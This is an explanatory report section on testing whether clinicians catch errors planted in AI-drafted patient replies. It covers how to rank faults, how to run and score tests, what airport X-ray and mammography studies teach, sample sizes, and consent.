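The chance of catching a fault is the hardest of the three to estimate in advance, because it is what the test is meant to measure. A hospital that guessed might have ranked the Septra overdose near the bottom, because a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse would all see the order. It is safer to assume at first that nobody will catch anything, then replace that assumption with the measured miss rates. In this invented example, a severe injury counts 100 times as much as a mild one.

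| Fault | Times a year | Severity weight | Score if nobody catches it | Miss rate in the test | Score after the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft omits emergency advice | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 65% | 1,300 |
| Dose has the wrong unit | 8 | 100 | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Filter files an emergency as routine | 5 | 100 | 500 | 90% | 450 |
| Draft misspells a drug's name | 400 | 1 | 400 | 65% | 260 |

The unit error falls from second place to last because staff are good at catching it. The filter's mistake is the rarest of the four but moves up to second because hardly anyone catches it. The hospital would fix the drafts first and then the filter.

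The ranking also depends on the weights, which are a moral judgement as much as a medical one. If a severe injury counted less than 20 times as much as a mild one, the misspelt name would start at the top of the list. Staff should therefore agree on the weights before they see the scores, and check whether a different choice would change what they test. They also shouldn't let good results on common, minor faults offset a failure on a severe one. Feier and colleagues similarly argue that a model's lowest scores are a better guide to clinical risk than its average.

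A low-ranked case may still be worth running early if it takes very little effort. A hospital could send one urgent test message through the filter before it recruits doctors for the display test, since this takes a few minutes and no clinician's time unless someone opens the message.

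## How can a test with planted errors be run and scored?

Once a hospital has decided which faults matter most, it needs to test whether clinicians catch them and score the results fairly. This section proposes a protocol that draws on experiments on clinicians, a simulation of chemotherapy ordering and the way airports test the staff who X-ray luggage. The main example is software that drafts replies to patients' messages.

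### Six steps

1. Testers choose the errors and write down in advance what would count as correcting each one.
2. Three clinicians who are not taking part grade the harm each error could do, without seeing one another's grades.
3. Testers mix the wrong drafts with correct ones in random order.
4. They assign clinicians at random to different versions of the screen, including one with no AI draft.
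5. The software records what each clinician opens, edits and sends, and how long each case takes.
6. Straight afterwards, a tester goes through the errors with each clinician in private and asks what they noticed.

The best errors to plant are ones that the software has made. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, found that over 80% of the AI-written notes in a pilot had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could have caused serious harm. They advise every organisation to run a similar pilot before adopting the software, to learn which errors are common there. Those errors could then be planted in a test.

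The score depends heavily on which errors the tester plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. A tester who planted only glaring errors could make almost any screen look safe. The hospital could prevent this by drawing errors at random, within each grade of severity, from those it has on file.

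Clinicians must also be able to catch each error from what is on the screen or in the record. Testers can check this by giving the cases to a few other clinicians, telling them that every draft contains an error, and letting them take as long as they like. If they still can't find an error, that case tests medical knowledge.

Each message should have two drafts, one correct and one wrong, and half the clinicians who get a draft should see each. Otherwise a high miss rate might only mean that the case was hard. The correct drafts also stop anyone from scoring well by rejecting everything, which is why the Leapfrog test includes harmless control orders. The group with no draft shows how many clinicians would have missed the danger unaided, which Biro's experiment could not show.

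Someone who doesn't know which screen the clinician used should compare the sent message with the answer written in step 1. Counting edits is not enough, as Biro's experiment showed.

### Vignettes, a copy of the record, or live work

| Setting | Main strength | Main weakness | What protects patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written vignettes | Cheap, and the same for everyone | No real screen, queue or interruptions | The patients are fictitious |
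| Copy of the record system | Same screens and clicks as at work | Clinicians know it is a test | The patients are fictitious and orders go nowhere |
| Live work | Normal workload, with errors as rare as usual | Slow, and harder to set up safely | A barrier that stops every planted error |

Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors*, used a copy of the record system at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The children's cancer department had moved to new ordering software in 2018 and kept seeing new kinds of mistakes. The team searched help-desk requests and incident reports and talked to staff, partly because hospital workers formally report fewer than one safety event in ten. The team then listed ten hazards they could not easily remove by changing the software's settings.

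The team built the ten hazards into five scenarios for a fictitious patient. In one scenario, the record already contained a wrong dose of mesna, a drug that protects the bladder during some chemotherapy, and the clinician had to notice it before signing. Participants also had to complete ordinary tasks without hazards, so that the hazards did not stand out. They could use a calculator or any reference they would use at work. A facilitator read out each case, watched in silence and filled in a checklist. The sessions were private, so that colleagues would not overhear mistakes or learn the cases in advance.

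About a year and a half after the software went live, eight clinicians caught an average of 5.5 of the ten hazards. Each then received a private debriefing and a confidential email, and the department held a group session. About three months later, the same eight caught an average of 7.4. Some of the improvement may come from remembering the answers, because the second round repeated the first and there was no comparison group. Wyatt and colleagues also cite an intensive-care simulation in Oregon, in which the average participant missed 59% of 14 hazards.

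The Mayo simulation was cheap because the hospital already had the copy, which it used for training, and the test records reset automatically every night. But every participant knew someone was watching, whereas clinicians tested during live work can forget about the test.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, showed that researchers can plant test cases in live clinical work. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to routine screening at a large teaching hospital. The images had made-up names and dates of birth. All 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising a planted case. The researchers blocked the cases from official interpretation, and a radiologist who tried to file an abnormal report learned then that the case was a test.

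For AI drafts, the planted message should come from a fictitious patient, because an error planted in a reply to a real patient would reach her if the barrier failed even once. A test with a fictitious patient still needs a barrier, because a doctor who spots the blood clot may phone the patient or call an ambulance. The phone number in the record should therefore reach the testers, and the software should reveal the test as soon as the doctor sends a reply or places an order. Testers should try this setup with harmless messages first.

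### What airports have learned

Airports have planted errors in live work for more than 20 years. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. According to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), US officials hoped the system would make screeners more diligent, and it would also record their responses.

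Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues explain in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the software usually projects a fake threat into between 1% and 4% of bag images. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener must examine the bag again without it, so that the fake threat can't distract them from a real one.

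The scores have consequences. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to the X-ray machine, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

Buser's team tested whether the scores deserve that weight, using 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found projected threats more often than real ones, so the score overstates how many real threats they would catch.

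One reason may be that some projections look fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them for the 2022 study, they judged about a third to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. But the effect on scores seems small. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, estimate that removing the one kind of flaw that made threats easier to find would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Testers of medical AI could check for the same problem by asking colleagues to pick out the planted drafts from a set that also includes ordinary ones.

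It is less clear that projection makes screeners better at their job. Detection rates at Buser's airport rose over the four years, but the screeners may just have become familiar with the images, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. The researchers also had no usable data on false alarms, so they could not tell whether screeners had become better at spotting threats or only more willing to report them. They warn that a screener who learns that a bag contains no projected threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all.

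The records can also show how working conditions affect detection. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study of projection data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on. Hospitals have little comparable evidence about clinicians who review AI output, and tests with planted errors could provide it.

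### Rare errors are harder to catch

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. About three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, whereas half the images in a standard laboratory search task contain the target.

Evans and colleagues planted mammograms in radiologists' routine work to test whether they miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic, where about 1% of cases had cancer, including the planted ones. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six in the laboratory. The two settings also differed in other ways, but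 the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

Adding reviewers may not solve the problem. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among white blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. A majority vote misses any cell that most of the voters miss, so it helps only when each person is usually right.

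People may also miss an AI system's errors more often when those errors are rare. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), people looked for a letter T among similar shapes, with help from a simulated AI that drew a box around its answer. When the AI was right half the time, people almost always noticed if the box contained the wrong shape. When it was right 95% of the time, they noticed significantly less often, although checking took only a glance. The evidence is thin, because each person in the 95% group saw only two errors of that kind, and a similar comparison in a follow-up experiment found no significant effect. When the AI failed to mark a T that was present, people did badly at every level of AI accuracy, and worse than people who had no AI.

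A test with many errors can therefore understate the miss rate. Biro's physicians missed two thirds of the errors when more than one draft in five was faulty, and they might miss more in a clinic where one in 50 is. Testers can't correct for this by scaling the result up. Misses were two and a half times as common in Evans's clinic as in the laboratory, but multiplying a 40% miss rate by that figure would give 100%, meaning that every error was missed.

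A test with realistically rare errors takes a lot of time. If a clinician spends three minutes on each draft, seeing four planted errors takes one hour when one draft in five is wrong, but ten hours when one in 50 is. A sensible compromise is to compare screen designs in a short simulation, then occasionally plant errors in live work to estimate the real miss rate.

Planting many errors in live work to keep clinicians alert is a different idea, with weaker support. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested a version of it on volunteers searching for simple shapes on a noisy background. They added images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with tumour-like shapes, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people had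 become better at telling images with a target from those without one. In an earlier version with letters, people took 22.8 seconds to clear an image, compared with 13.5 seconds without the added images.

The balance between misses and false alarms can still matter. Epping's team ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images, and varied the mix of images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work when half of the feedback images showed such cells than when a fifth did. A hospital might welcome that shift for emergencies, even with more false alarms.

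### What to count

The basic score is the miss rate, which is the share of planted errors still in the message the clinician sends. The score should depend on what people do, because that can differ from their opinion of an output. The experts in *EduPanel* let 56% of the planted errors pass without objection, but they changed their own ratings in only 21% of those tests, not much more often than when the AI was right (17%).

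A plain miss rate counts a misspelt name the same as a missed blood clot. To weight the rate by severity, testers divide the total weight of the missed errors by the total weight of all the planted errors. In this invented example, 24 clinicians use each screen, and each clinician sees one severe error (weight 100), one moderate error (weight 10) and two mild errors (weight 1 each).

| Screen | Severe errors missed | Moderate errors missed | Mild errors missed | Plain miss rate | Weighted miss rate |
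|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 36 of 48 | 56% | 28% |
| B | 12 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 14 of 48 | 38% | 49% |

Clinicians using screen B catch more errors but miss twice as many of the severe ones, though that difference could be due to chance. Severe errors carry 89% of the weight, so the weighted score depends almost entirely on 24 results per screen, although the test planted 96 errors. A hospital mainly concerned with severe errors should plant mostly severe errors.

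Testers also need to measure the share of correct drafts that clinicians reject and the time they spend on each case. Suppose a new screen cuts the miss rate from 65% to 40%, but clinicians using it reject 8% of correct drafts instead of 5% and take 20 seconds longer over each draft. If 2% of drafts are wrong, then for every 10,000 drafts the clinicians catch 50 more errors, discard 294 more good drafts and spend 56 more hours. Catching each extra error takes about 67 more minutes of reading, plus the time to replace six good drafts. That extra work is easy to justify if the error is a missed blood clot, but hard to justify if it is a clumsy phrase.

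When the AI gives an opinion instead of a draft, testers can ask for the clinician's own answer first and calculate two reliance ratios:

switching ratio = wrong first answers changed to match correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met correct advice

keeping ratio = correct first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all correct first answers that met wrong advice

Suppose 24 clinicians each see 20 cases, with correct advice in 16 and wrong advice in four, and 70% of their first answers are right whichever advice follows. Correct advice then follows about 115 wrong first answers. If clinicians switch in 69 of those cases, the switching ratio is 60%. Wrong advice follows about 67 correct first answers, and if clinicians keep 40 of them, the keeping ratio is also 60%. In the other 29 or so cases with wrong advice, the clinician's first answer was already wrong. These cases don't enter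 the keeping ratio, but they count towards the miss rate if the final answer repeats the advice.

Bo and colleagues use a looser version of the keeping ratio, which also gives credit for keeping a wrong answer when the advice was wrong in a different way. That is reasonable for measuring independence, but keeping a wrong answer does not help the patient. Testers should also report the two ratios separately, because Bo's single score is 1.5 both for people who follow 90% of helpful advice and 60% of unhelpful advice and for people who follow 30% of helpful advice and 20% of unhelpful advice.

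### Why trust surveys can't replace these scores

Asking staff how much they trust the software takes far less work than planting errors, but the answers may reveal little, as Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) show in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students judged whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal, with advice from an AI. The researchers made the advice worse in stages, from 90% correct for the first ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

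Average trust fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, while participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Since there were only two possible answers and the AI was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, participants must have given the AI's wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. A hospital that relied on a trust survey would have seen only a slight drop, even though the AI had become wrong every time.

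People can also accept advice that they trust less. In Choudhury's pilot, participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy but still accepted half of them. A survey can help explain a miss rate or predict whether staff will use a tool, but it can't show which errors get through.

Calculating the reliance ratios requires participants to answer before they see the AI's advice, and asking them to do so may change the behaviour that the test is meant to measure. In the heart-sound experiment, half the participants gave their own answer first. On the last ten recordings, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's advice first. If clinicians don't normally answer before seeing the advice at work, testers should calculate the ratios in a separate session.

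### How many errors and how many clinicians

Suppose clinicians miss 65% of errors with the current screen, and the hospital hopes that a new one will cut this to 40%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall that large (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If every result were independent, the number of planted errors needed for each screen would be:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.60) ÷ (0.65 − 0.40)² ≈ 59

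Each clinician's results tend to be alike, because a careful clinician catches most of the errors they see and a hurried one misses most. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than different people's results) to 1 (the person catches everything or nothing). To allow for this correlation, testers multiply the 59 errors by 1 + (errors per clinician − 1) × correlation. With four errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.6, so the test needs about 95 errors for each screen, or 24 clinicians.

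| Planted errors per clinician | Errors needed per screen | Clinicians needed per screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 |
| 4 | 95 | 24 |
| 10 | 165 | 17 |
| 20 | 283 | 15 |

Showing each clinician four errors instead of one reduces the number of clinicians needed per screen by 35, but going from ten errors to 20 reduces it by only two. With a correlation of 0.2, the test needs at least 12 clinicians per screen, however many errors each one sees. That correlation is an assumption, and a small pilot would give a better estimate.

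Detecting a smaller improvement takes a much larger test. To detect a fall from 65% to 55%, the hospital would need about 150 clinicians per screen, each seeing four errors, which is more than most hospitals could spare. Several hospitals could pool their results if they used the same cases. They should also vary the errors, because if every clinician sees the same four faulty drafts, even a very large test measures only how people respond to those four.

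If clinicians catch all 60 planted errors, their true miss rate may still be as high as about 5%, because a group that misses one error in 20 has roughly a 5% chance of catching 60 in a row. If 15 clinicians saw four errors each, with the same correlation as before, the upper limit is closer to 8%. In a hospital with 200 wrong drafts a year, an 8% miss rate could mean 16 wrong messages.

### Consent, staff trust and repeat tests

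People who know they are being tested probably check more carefully than usual. In live work, a hospital can reduce this effect by asking for consent well in advance, as Evans and colleagues did, and not saying when the cases will appear. Knowing that some drafts are planted may still make clinicians more alert. If so, the measured miss rate applies only while the programme runs, which is a reason to keep it running.

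Staff who refuse to take part may differ from those who agree, so testers should report how many declined. Testers should also give staff something in return for taking part. At the Mayo Clinic, the department set aside time for the sessions, and seven of the eight participants wanted to do more.

Punishing people for missed errors would be unpopular and also unfair, because a few planted errors give little information about an individual. Buser's team found that a screener had to see about 100 projected images before the scores could even roughly separate stronger from weaker screeners, and more than 200 on average before they were reliable enough to justify consequences such as compulsory retraining. With four planted errors per clinician and a correlation of 0.2, about half the variation between clinicians' scores would be due to chance. The hospital should still decide beforehand what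 it will do if one person misses nearly every severe error, since breaking a promise of confidentiality would probably end staff cooperation.

The results are better evidence about how the work is set up than about the people doing it. BMJ Future Health calls it a fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably correct a complex AI system while caring for patients. If clinicians miss a large share of the planted errors, the first remedy to consider is a change to the software. Wyatt's team took the same view and used training only for the hazards it could not remove.

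Patients need more protection than staff. Testers should never plant a wrong answer in reply to someone's question about their own health, because the person might act on it before the debriefing. They can instead give volunteers a made-up illness to ask about, as the Oxford team did, and correct every wrong answer before the volunteers leave. Simulated users can help find broken test cases before volunteers arrive, but the Oxford experiment showed that they can't replace real people in measuring the miss rate.

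A result also goes out of date when the supplier updates the model. Repeating the full comparison, with 24 clinicians on each of two screens for an hour each, would take 48 hours of clinicians' time, or 576 hours a year if updates arrive monthly. After a routine update, testers could rerun the cases through the software alone and look for new kinds of error. They should bring clinicians back if the errors or the screen have changed, or if the model has become so much more accurate that reviewers may check its output less carefully.

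A live programme can collect results between full tests. If 50 clinicians each receive one planted error a month, the hospital collects 600 results a year, and a clinician who handles 1,000 messages a month would hardly notice the addition. One month's 50 results are enough to show that the miss rate has jumped from 40% to 70% after an update, but not to detect a rise of five points. The testers would need a steady supply of new errors, because clinicians will start to recognise the old ones.
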